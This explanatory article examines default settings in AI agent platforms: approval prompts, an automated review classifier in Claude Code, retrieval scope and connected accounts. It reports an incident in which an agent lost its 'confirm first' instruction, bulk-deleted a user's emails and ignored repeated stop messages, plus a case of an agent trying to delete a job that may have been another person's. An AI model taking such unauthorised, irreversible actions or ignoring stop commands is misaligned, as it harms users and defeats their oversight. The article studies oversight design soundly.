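# Default settings in AI agent platforms: the trade-offs they settle, how long they last and who answers for them

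## What agent platforms are and what their default settings decide

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or an order database, to carry out a task over several steps. An agent platform, often sold as an "agent builder", is a product in which people build and run such agents. Examples are Microsoft's Copilot Studio and the workspace agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A platform has settings for what an agent may do, whose data it may read and when it must stop to ask a person for permission. The company that makes the platform, the platform vendor, has to give each setting a starting value, called the default. The default applies to every agent unless someone chooses a different value.

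### How an agent works

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop that a chair arrived with a broken leg, and an employee asks the shop's support agent to deal with it. The model receives the request, standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use, then makes a plan. In its guide to Copilot Studio, Microsoft calls the language model that does this planning the orchestrator. It works out what the user wants, picks a tool or an information source for each step and puts the steps in order. For the broken chair, the plan might be to find the order, check the returns policy, book a replacement and write to the customer.

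Finding the order and checking the policy are searches. In Microsoft's design the knowledge sources are read-only, so a search cannot alter a record, though it can return something the employee should not see. Booking the replacement and sending the email are write actions, which change something outside the conversation. For a write action, the model fills in a request to a tool, such as an address and text for an email, and the platform's software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which moves on to the next step or generates a message telling the employee that the job is done.

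The model only requests actions, and other software carries them out. That software can refuse a request, or hold it and show an approval prompt asking a person to allow or refuse the action. This check matters to builders because they do not know in advance exactly which steps an agent will take. The orchestrator chooses tools largely by how well their names and descriptions match the task. Copilot Studio agents can also start on a schedule or when a database changes, without a message from anyone, so there may be nobody around to answer a prompt.

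### Building an agent without code

The person who sets up an agent is its builder, and the people who run the finished agent are its end users. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes how to make a working agent from a template in a few steps: open the templates, select one, choose the tools, create the agent and refine the draft.

The furniture shop's support manager, following this route, might pick a customer-support template, connect the company's email and document storage, rewrite two sentences of the instructions so that replies carry the shop's name, try one sample question and share the agent with a team of twelve. The team could be answering customers with it by the afternoon. The manager would have chosen the template, tools, some of the wording and the audience, and left every other setting at its default.

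| Setting the manager never opened | Options on OpenAI's platform | What it settles for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of write actions | Always ask, never ask, or a custom rule for particular actions | Whether an employee sees an email before it goes out |
| Account behind each connection | Each end user's own, or one account for everyone | Whose mail and files the agent can reach |
| Action constraints | None, or rules such as a single permitted email domain or a single readable document | How far a mistaken action can spread |
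| Model and reasoning effort | The builder's choice | Speed, cost and quality of answers |
| Schedule | None, or a recurring run | Whether the agent works when nobody is watching |

OpenAI sets write approvals to "always ask" by default, so the shop's employees will see each email before the agent sends it. Having no action constraint is also a default, although no menu lists it as one. A builder who adds no rule gets an agent that may write to any address. The template's instructions are defaults too, since somebody at the vendor or in the company wrote them and the manager changed only two sentences.

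### What a default is, and four things that resemble it

A default applies without anyone choosing it, and somebody can change it. A hard limit also applies automatically, but the person subject to it cannot change it. For example, OpenAI requires every app that an agent uses in the messaging service Slack to run on a shared connection, one account that serves everybody who uses the agent. The shop's manager can either accept that or not use the agent in Slack. Often the same setting is optional for one party and fixed for another. A builder can choose whether to add an action constraint, but the agent cannot go outside it once it is in place. The constraint covers only what the agent may ask an app to do. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops the agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but another permitted search can still return an email containing that word.

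Vendors publish sensible advice on setting up agents, but it has no effect until someone follows it. OpenAI advises builders who set up a shared connection to use a service account, which belongs to a function rather than a person, and to give it only the access the job needs. Microsoft advises builders to separate the actions an agent may perform without asking from those that need the user's confirmation in the chat and those that need someone else's approval. It also advises them to keep payments and deletions in fixed step-by-step flows. If a vendor's default differs from its recommendation, builders who change nothing get the default.

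A model may also check with the user before deleting a file because its developer trained it to. That behaviour doesn't appear in any menu, and it can vary with the wording of a request or the length of a task. It can also disappear when the platform switches to a different model, even if no settings change. The default model therefore comes with a set of trained behaviours.

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest of the four to mistake for a setting, because the two can have the same wording. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then saw it delete messages from her real inbox. The researcher was Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on her Mac mini. According to Yue's posts of 23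 February 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a toy inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text compresses the earlier part of its session and carries on. By Yue's account, the compressed version no longer contained the instruction.

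The agent began to trash old mail in bulk. Yue wrote from her phone "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer and stopped it by killing the running processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The OECD's incident entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but an AI wrote the summary that gives this figure.

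Yue's instruction was part of the text the model read, so it worked only while it remained there and the model followed it. Her later messages had the same weakness. An intervention outside the model stopped the agent. An enforced approval setting is also outside the model, in the software that executes tool requests, so compaction cannot erase it. That software holds a delete command until a person answers, even if the model no longer has any record of being told to wait.

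Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and either forwards each request, turns it into an approval prompt or blocks it. The program must first classify what a tool does, and when the classifier is confident but wrong, the program can enforce the wrong rule. On 100 unseen tools, many of them deliberately hard cases, the classifier agreed with human labellers about the main type of action 90 per cent of the time.

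### Who can change a setting

Five parties influence how an agent behaves, and each can choose only among the options the previous one left open. The model developer trains the model. The platform vendor decides which settings exist, what values they can take and which values are the defaults. An administrator in the customer's organisation then sets limits for the people who build agents there. On OpenAI's platform, administrators decide for each role whether its members may run agents, build them, publish them to the company directory, or publish them with connections that use the builder's own account. At launch, the product was off by default for Enterprise customers, so an administrator had to turn it on before anyone in the organisation could build an agent.

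The builder comes next, and OpenAI divides that role between an agent's owner and colleagues with editing rights. The owner controls everything about the agent that the administrator allows. Editors can rewrite its instructions and configure supported apps, but cannot delete it, set up its channels or let other people edit it. The end user has the least power. A member of the furniture shop's team can read the agent's instructions, see its tools and answer its approval prompts, but cannot turn those prompts on or off.

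One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training models and selling a platform to run them on. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, told investors in July that its catalogue held over 11,000 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The company that shaped a model's behaviour is therefore often not the one that set the defaults around it. When a vendor's default reaches an end user unchanged, an administrator and a builder have usually both left it in place. They may have agreed with it, lacked permission to change it or not known it was there.

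Vendors can also change a default after release, and the effect depends on how the platform stores the value. For some settings, the platform copies the default into each agent when someone creates it. A new default then reaches only agents built afterwards, and older ones keep the old value until somebody edits them. Other settings stay blank, and the platform looks up the current default every time the agent runs. A change then reaches every existing agent whose builder left the setting alone, possibly overnight. Looking up the value lets a vendor fix a dangerous default in all these agents at once, but also lets it loosen a careful one. Copying the value protects organisations from unexpected changes but leaves old mistakes in place. It also means that nobody can tell from the stored data whether a builder considered the default and kept it or never saw it.

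A default billing setting can commit a customer to charges that nobody there decided to accept. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that from 1 December 2026 Microsoft turns on usage-based billing by default for Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, a licence for organisations with up to 300 seats. The preset ceiling is 4,000 credits per user per month, and setting it to zero switches the billing off. An organisation with 300 users that keeps the preset values has therefore agreed to pay for up to 1.2 million credits a month.

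### Why a default settles a question of values

Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents, since the launch in May. On its earnings call in late July, Microsoft put the figure at nearly 40 million across tens of thousands of companies. That is very roughly 400 to 2,000 agents per company on average, too many for an administrator to sensibly review one at a time. Duprey (2026) points out in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* that the registry also includes agents built on technology from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. The total therefore measures how many agents large organisations now track, not how many run on any one vendor's defaults.

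Take an imaginary platform with a hundredth of that number, 500,000 deployments, where a deployment is one agent in use with its own settings. Say that 80 per cent of them keep the default for write approvals, that each attempts 20 write actions a day and that a person needs 10 seconds to read and answer a prompt. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic carries over to real ones:

- 500,000 × 0.8 = 400,000 deployments on the default
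- 400,000 × 20 = 8 million write actions a day
- 8 million × 10 seconds ≈ 22,000 hours of attention a day, if the default is to ask

That is a full working day for nearly 2,800 people, and the organisations save all of it if the default is to act at once. Suppose that one write action in a thousand is overreach, an action outside what the user asked for. With no prompts, 8,000 such actions go ahead every day without anyone having the chance to refuse. Divided among those 8,000 actions, the time spent answering prompts would be about 2 hours and 47 minutes for each case of overreach put in front of a person, and more for each one stopped if people sometimes click "allow" without looking.

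Whether preventing an overreach is worth that much of an employee's time depends on the harm it would do. The time is far too much to spend preventing an unwanted calendar entry, but very little to spend preventing the deletion of a patient's records. Better measurement would make the estimates more accurate, but it would not settle how many hours of an employee's time a stranger's lost file is worth. That question is harder because the employee spends the time while the stranger loses the file. A wide retrieval scope, the set of files, messages and websites an agent may search, raises a similar question because it allows fuller answers but reduces the privacy of whoever wrote the files.

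The trade-off is the same for one agent as for 400,000, because the number of deployments cancels out. At scale, though, the vendor makes the judgement instead of the builder. A builder who sets approvals for a single agent knows whether it books meetings or handles medical files, whereas the vendor picks one value for both. Some of the 400,000 agents would have had the same value even if the platform had made their builders choose, so the vendor's influence is limited to the rest.

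## Acting at once or asking first

A vendor that has to pick one approval setting for every agent can let the agent act at once or make it ask first, and the largest vendors have chosen differently. OpenAI's workspace agents ask first by default, according to its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April. For some apps, the builder can change the setting to "Never ask", which removes the prompt for everyone who runs the agent. Administrators decide which apps and write actions are available in the workspace, and they can limit the values a request may contain.

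Microsoft chose the opposite default. Builders in Copilot Studio can give an agent a workflow, a fixed sequence of steps, as one of its tools. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* listed an option for these tools called "Ask the end user before running", set to No by default. On the same page, Microsoft recommended the option for sensitive or regulated domains and "when making changes on behalf of the user". Most write actions are changes on behalf of the user, so the default contradicted the recommendation in most cases where the setting matters. The option was already opt-in around the start of 2024, when Microsoft's *Use plugin actions in Copilot Studio (preview)* described it as a checkbox, useful for actions such as updating a record.

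If the furniture shop's manager had instead built the support agent in Copilot Studio, added a workflow to send the email and left every setting at its default, the email about the broken chair would have gone straight to the customer.

Microsoft has since announced a stronger control. *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a product roadmap entry of 1 September, describes a switch for each tool in each agent. When the switch is on, the agent's request stops and a description of the intended action appears in the chat. A person can then approve it, approve it for the rest of the session or deny it. Microsoft describes the switch as independent of the agent's instructions, unlike the instruction Yue typed to OpenClaw. The entry listed the feature as "in development", with general release due the same month. It does not state the default, but because the switch lets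 builders require approval, it is presumably off until one of them turns it on.

### Claude Code's move to automated review

Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The person who sets it up is often the person who uses it, so the vendor's default can reach the user directly. For most of its history, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

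The switch was aimed at people who had never chosen a setting. Anyone with a pinned default kept it, and so did teams whose administrator had set one. Users who had picked another default might see one prompt offering the new one. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend the default to these customers the following month. It also stopped charging subscribers for the text the classifier processes, so the new setting no longer cost them more than the old one.

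On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. Users who had left the setting alone therefore moved from approval prompts to automated review without doing anything, though they saw a notice in the product.

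According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without review in this mode. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user inspect the changes afterwards. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons through the case and may still allow the action.

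The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It does not read the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so arguments from the agent or a malicious web page cannot lead it to approve a command. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is available to ask.

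Anthropic gave both safety and speed as reasons for the switch. On safety, it argued that people approve nearly every prompt, often by reflex. On speed, it reported that auto-mode users at Team and Enterprise customers submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users had opted in, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of people and projects that suit the mode.

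### What other products do, and what researchers have proposed

Documentation gives the value of a setting, but testing is needed to see how the product behaves. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June of that year. They set up each agent in a clean environment, granted it a few permissions, gave it tasks that needed them and then withdrew the permissions to see whether it stopped. The table compares three of these agents with the products above.

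| Product | What happens before a write action by default | As of | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | A person approves | 29 April 2026 | The builder, for some apps |
| Copilot Studio workflow tools | The agent acts at once | June 2026 | The builder, tool by tool |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team | Automated review | 14 August 2026 | The user or an administrator |
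| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | A person approves | May–June 2026 | The user, for a whole session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A person approves | May–June 2026 | No setting found |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The agent acts at once | May–June 2026 | No setting found |

The last two rows describe two modes of ChatGPT that users can choose between. In chat mode, it needed explicit approval for every action that had a permission attached. In agent mode, where the model controls a browser on a remote machine, it opened Gmail without asking, and Michael and Roesner found no way to allow or forbid its actions.

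A permission label can also mislead. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was sent marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little damage, but a user who had read the menu would have expected a prompt, and the menu offered no way to require one every time. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had a related fault. A session kept its access to a folder for as long as the session stayed in the app's history, and the user could not revoke that access in the app.

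Michael and Roesner compared these products with 21 research proposals and systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set their own permissions. Twelve of the 21 try to save users effort, for instance by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven express permissions in a formal language. Twelve enforce permissions with ordinary code or a person's decision rather than a model's judgement. None fully combines all these features. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial agents do.

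Users of the commercial agents mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and a model whose decisions they could neither see nor control. A vendor can only choose a default from the settings it has built. If users could write a rule once and have software apply it consistently, fewer actions would need a prompt or a model's decision. OpenAI's action constraints are close to this, but the builder, not the end user, writes them.

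### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent is about to take an action. The probability that the user does not want it is q, and an unwanted action does harm h. If the agent asks for approval first, a reviewer who sees the request stops an unwanted action with probability d. Each request imposes a burden c, mostly in the reviewer's time.

- Acting at once costs q × h on average.
- Asking costs c every time, plus the harm from unwanted actions that the reviewer lets through, which is q × (1 − d) × h.

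Asking is cheaper when c + q × (1 − d) × h is less than q × h. Subtracting the harm that gets through from both sides leaves a short rule: ask when

**q × d × h > c**

Suppose a shop's agent sends refund emails, 1 per cent of them are wrong, each wrong one costs $50, and the reviewer catches every mistake. The reviewer is paid $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and takes 20 seconds to read each request, so c is $0.20. The left side is 0.01 × 1 × $50 = $0.50, which is more than c. Over 1,000 emails, the shop spends $200 on checking and avoids $500 of losses.

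On the same figures, asking stops being worthwhile if fewer than 0.4 per cent of the emails are wrong, if a mistake costs less than $20, or if checking takes more than 50 seconds. The same is true if the reviewer catches fewer than 40 per cent of the mistakes, and people who answer many prompts can catch far fewer.

Weighing these quantities goes back to Eric Horvitz, who proposed in 1999 that software use expected utility to decide when to act and when to involve the user. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) credits Horvitz with the approach and notes that it covers single decisions, whereas an agent's task is a long chain of them.

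The rule gives a platform a reason not to use the same setting for every action. Suppose the shop's agent makes 90 calendar entries and sends 10 refund emails in a week, 1 per cent of each are wrong, and a wrong calendar entry costs $1.

| Setting | Cost of attention | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |
| Never ask | $0 | $5.90 | $5.90 |
| Ask before emails only | $2.00 | $0.90 | $2.90 |

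With these numbers, "never ask" works better than "always ask", but treating the two tools differently works better than either. Microsoft's switch for each tool and OpenAI's custom approvals both allow this, but the builder has to open the menu to set it up.

The same calculation applies to automated review. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 52 real cases of overreach, and it missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If its miss rate were the same for the refund emails, the remaining expected harm would be 0.01 × 0.17 × $50, or 8.5 cents an email. A reviewer who never makes a mistake costs 20 cents an email, so the classifier is cheaper as long as running it and handling its false alarms cost less than 11.5 cents an email.

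The advantage reverses once a mistake costs more than about $118, because the harm that the classifier lets through then exceeds the 20 cents that a perfect reviewer would cost. That threshold is uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent, which would put the threshold between roughly $70 and $210. Anthropic does not calculate a threshold, but it says that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it advises against using the classifier to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

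### Permanent harm and harm to other people

Measuring harm in money leaves out whether anyone can undo it. Under the rule, a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 counts the same as a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $50,000, since both come to 50 cents an action. But the furniture shop could absorb many $50 losses, while one $50,000 loss might close it. The shop would also struggle to estimate the smaller probability, because it could expect to see only one case in about 100,000 actions.

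Asking first also keeps a choice open. If the agent asks before permanently deleting a folder, the shop can still keep it or delete it later. This is a reason to ask about permanent actions even when asking is slightly worse on average. Zhou and colleagues, whose own method counts only time, suggest that future systems might need compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

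The rule also counts all harm equally, whoever suffers it. Suppose a bad refund email loses the customer $40 and the shop $10. A prompt still prevents 50 cents of harm per email, but only 10 cents of that is the shop's, and the shop pays 20 cents for the prompt. A shop that counted only its own losses would turn the prompt off. An agent's mistake can also harm the user's colleagues. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else.

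Anthropic's classifier deals with both problems by sorting actions into types. It comes with more than twenty blocking rules, which cover permanent losses, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and interference with other people's work, such as changing shared resources that the agent did not create. Nobody has to estimate how likely each action is to cause harm or how bad the harm would be. The classifier must still determine whether the user authorised the action, and it most often goes wrong there. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

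### Several agents and one person's attention

In the worked example, c is a fixed 20 seconds. But when one person supervises several agents, answering one makes the others wait, so the time lost to a question depends on what else is in the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can either search existing records for that information or do work that does not depend on it, and it can also ask the one person all the agents share. That person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

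In an example with three tasks, Wang and colleagues show that which question a person should answer first depends on what else is in the queue. Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.10 against 6.14 for starting with B. If there is also a task C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can resolve, it is better to start with B, at 7.36 against 7.65 for starting with A, because A's agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free for C. They prove from this that no priority score calculated from each task alone can always give the right order, since A and B are the same in both cases.

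They then designed a method that counts the delay to other tasks against each question. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The method needs a central controller with information on every agent and on the odds that a search will succeed. Approval settings on the platforms above apply to a single agent, tool or session, so a builder who leaves "always ask" in place cannot know how many other agents will be asking the same employee.

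Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with plenty of other work can be right to ask sooner. A purchasing agent that still has to calculate costs should ask the manager about the acceptable delivery time immediately and do the calculation while it waits. If it had nothing else to do, it should look through past orders before asking. In one of their numerical cases, giving the agent one more unit of useful work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 per cent under the optimal policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it is designed.

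Another approach is to ration questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one to three questions per task on eight language models in simulated customer service. It measured the burden on the user with a score that rises with each question, and by more if the question is hard to read or was not worth asking. The limits cut this burden by 36 to 73 per cent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task score they had earned with unlimited questions.

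Zhang and colleagues limited only the questions that an agent chooses to ask, many of which it could have answered itself. They exempted compulsory confirmations, so their result does not show that a platform could safely limit approval prompts. When they also had agents check each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier replies, the burden fell by a further 13 per cent with little loss in task score.

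### When the question comes

A check early in a task can save more than a check at the end, because an agent that goes wrong at step two may base every later step on the mistake. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once checking the work only at the end and once also checking it at points that a scheduling method chose to minimise the expected total time.

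With the intermediate checks, people finished in 229 seconds on average instead of 265, a saving of 13.54 per cent. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred working that way. The saving was about 29 per cent when the agent's mistake came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent slower. Each check also took less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

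The study compared checkpoints with checking at the end, so it does not show whether a few checkpoints are better than a prompt before every action. Participants also inspected work the agent had already done, which is fine for a shopping cart but too late for an email already sent to a customer. Such checkpoints can save time on reversible steps, but permanent steps still need a prompt beforehand.

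The best time to ask a question also depends on what the agent does not know. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task instructions and supplied it at different points during the agent's run. They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never received the missing information succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks. Supplying it 10 per cent of the way through the run raised this to 78 per cent, nearly as high as with complete instructions from the start. Waiting until 30 per cent of the way through lowered the success rate to 50 per cent, and 70 per cent of the way through, the information no longer helped. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly, and agents could sometimes work them out by exploring.

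Left to themselves, the models asked at the wrong times. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Vendors have since released several generations of models, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the spread shows how much the default model can affect how often an agent asks.

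An approval prompt can only stop the action under review, but a good question at the start can lower the error rate, q, for every action that follows. If one 20-second question cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent over the next 40 refund emails, it prevents 40 × 0.005 × $50 = $10 of expected harm for 20 cents.

The two kinds of question also have separate defaults. In Copilot Studio, a workflow tool's inputs default to "Dynamically fill with AI", so the agent looks for each value in the conversation and asks the user if it finds none. With Microsoft's defaults, a refund agent that doesn't know which order the customer means will ask for the order number, then pay the refund without asking for approval. If it picks up the wrong order number from earlier in the conversation, it won't ask anything.

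## Searching widely or narrowly

An agent that doesn't ask the user for a fact has to find it somewhere else, and another group of defaults sets where it looks. A wide retrieval scope reduces privacy and doesn't always give a better answer, because it brings in more files that look relevant but aren't.

### From question to answer

Suppose a warehouse worker at the furniture shop asks the company's human-resources agent, "My father is having surgery. How many paid days off can I take?" The agent answers in five steps, and settings at each step can widen or narrow the information the worker receives.

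The model first turns the question into a search. Microsoft says that for web searches in Copilot Studio, this is a brief keyword query, which here might be "paid leave parent surgery". Memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions, can add details to the query, such as the fact that the worker is part-time. Mastra's *Configuration*, a guide to the agent builder in a developer toolkit, explains how an administrator can make memory a default too, by switching it on for every new agent.

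The platform then searches whichever sources the agent has, such as document folders, mailboxes, chats and the web. Each extra source widens the search, though Microsoft limits a Copilot Studio search to 25 knowledge sources, not counting uploaded files.

Next, the platform drops any result that the account the agent connects through isn't allowed to open. If that is the worker's own account, the worker gets only what they could have opened anyway, but if it is somebody else's, the filter applies that person's rights. The platform also has to filter before it shortens the list. If it took the ten best matches first and then removed the forbidden ones, the worker might get nothing even though a policy the account could open ranked eleventh.

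The best matches then go to the model. Passing on more matches makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but it costs more and gives the model more text to misread. Microsoft's guide to knowledge sources in Agent Builder, a simpler product than Copilot Studio, lists no setting for how many matches are passed on, and neither does OpenAI's help page for workspace agents.

Finally, the model writes an answer for the worker from the search results, its instructions and what it learned in training. If the search finds no leave policy, the model may give a plausible answer based on how other companies treat leave. Agent Builder has a switch called "Only use specified sources". When it is on, the agent answers questions that need a look-up from the builder's sources or replies that it found nothing. Microsoft says Agent Builder cannot completely block the model from using its general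 knowledge.

### What a new agent can search

OpenAI's workspace agents start with few sources or none, and the builder adds each app, file and tool, including web search. Sitecore, which makes software for running websites, instead switches on every tool in its agent product by default, including web search, according to its *Agentic studio settings*.

Microsoft's Agent Builder used to leave most of these choices to the builder. As of April 2026, builders themselves added websites, chats, email and folders in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. But "people data", such as colleagues' job titles and reporting lines, was on from the start if the builder had a Copilot licence. Agent Builder also picked sources itself if the builder described the agent in plain language instead of filling in the form, matching them to the description.

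Microsoft announced a wider default in a customer message that appears in itelio's *Agent Builder capabilities update*. Since late August 2026, new agents have started with their capabilities turned on and with access similar to that of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's general office assistant. Builders can still adjust the capabilities. Existing agents kept their settings, so an agent built in July may search different sources from one built in September with identical instructions.

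Microsoft did not list the capabilities in that message, and it uses the word "capabilities" in two ways. *Building Smarter Agents*, a Microsoft presentation from June (Goldie, 2026), listed two in the Agent Builder menu, running code and creating images, each of which a builder had to turn on. Microsoft's technical specification for these agents also counts web search, SharePoint, email, chats and meetings as capabilities.

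The change has little effect on privacy if the August message referred only to the two in the menu, but if it referred to the longer list, a new agent can search much of what its user can open. The comparison with Microsoft 365 Copilot suggests the longer list, since Microsoft says that assistant draws on an organisation's emails, meetings and documents. An administrator can check by creating a blank agent and looking at its switches.

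A builder who turns on a source can also limit how much of it the agent may search. Under Microsoft's specification, current as of June 2026, if the builder sets no limit, the agent can usually search everything in the source that the user has permission to see.

| Source | What the agent may search if the builder leaves the scope blank | How the builder can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Web | All sites | Name up to four sites |
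| SharePoint and OneDrive files | All of the organisation's | Name sites, folders or files |
| Teams chats | All channels, meeting chats, group chats and one-to-one chats | Name up to five |
| Meetings | All | Name up to five |
| Email | All folders | Name folders |
| People | Basic details, such as names, skills and reporting lines | Add documents, emails and messages the user has in common with them |

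Leaving the people setting blank gives the agent the minimum, so Microsoft could have designed the other sources the same way. The limits also restrict builders' choices. For example, a builder whose agent needs six chats has to leave one out or include them all.

Agent Builder offers fewer ways to narrow a search than the specification allows. As of April, builders who added email had to include the agent user's whole mailbox, and they could not select individual meetings. Some narrowing also costs extra. Microsoft let builders restrict certain connectors, which link an agent to outside systems, to one project or folder, but only in organisations with its E5 licence, according to Microsoft's *Scoped knowledge support for declarative agents in VIP connectors*.

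Sometimes only an administrator can narrow the search. By default, Microsoft's connector for Confluence, a product for internal wikis, indexes every page and blog post. Administrators had little control over this until November 2026, when they became able to filter by space and by conditions such as a page's age, according to Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Microsoft has widened web access in stages. In November 2023 it introduced two switches for web content in Copilot: an organisation-wide switch that was on by default and a user switch that was off by default. From late March 2024 both were on by default unless an administrator had already changed the organisation's setting, according to Microsoft's *Copilot responses improved with web content*. Web search was also on by default in Copilot Studio when Kema (2026), in *[Copilot Studio] I tried answer based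 on files in Knowledge* tested it in June. Microsoft advises organisations to keep web search on and use security groups to control who has it.

A web search also sends information out. Microsoft says Copilot builds its Bing query from a few words of the user's prompt or an uploaded file, so the warehouse worker's query might include "parent surgery". Microsoft promises not to use such queries for advertising or for training its foundation models, but a question about an employer's leave policy rarely needs a web search.

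### How width affects the answer

Both vendors warn that more material can make an agent worse. Microsoft tells builders that limiting an agent to specific chats makes its answers more accurate and relevant. OpenAI cautions that adding files may reduce performance, and that a very large collection may stop the agent from running. Neither gives measurements, but a simple model can show how searching more widely could hurt performance.

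Suppose the leave policy is in one file, and every other file has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ranking above it. In a folder of 200 files, an average of 0.2 files will rank higher, so the policy will almost certainly be among the ten results sent to the model. In a search of 50,000 files, about 50 will rank higher, so the policy will almost certainly be left out.

Better ranking can make up for searching more files. If each file's chance of ranking above the policy falls to 1 in 10,000, about five of the 50,000 files will do so, and the policy will usually make the top ten again. Microsoft's case for wide search depends on this kind of improvement. In November 2026 it announced that Microsoft 365 takes in 90 billion emails, 15 billion chat messages and 10 billion new files a week, and said that its retrieval system, Work IQ, can identify what matters and ignore the rest. But old versions are harder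 to filter out than random files. Last year's handbook covers the same topic as this year's in nearly the same words, so a search that matches topics well will rank both highly.

A narrow search has a different weakness, which is that it can't find anything outside its folder. Let s be the share of questions whose answers are outside. Suppose the narrow agent correctly answers 98 per cent of the questions that its folder covers and none of the others, while the wide agent correctly answers 80 per cent of all questions. The narrow agent does better overall when

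**(1 − s) × 0.98 > 0.80**

That is true as long as s is below about 18 per cent. An agent that answers questions about leave probably meets this condition, because most of the answers are in the policy folder. An agent that helps sales staff find who has dealt with a customer before probably doesn't, because the answer could be in anyone's email. A vendor setting one default for both agents doesn't know s for either.

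### Whose account the agent uses

The account an agent connects with can widen its search more than any list of sources. Copilot Studio, much like OpenAI's platform, lets builders choose that account, and by default they can use either their own credentials or the end user's. Microsoft warns that if builders use their own, an end user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits.

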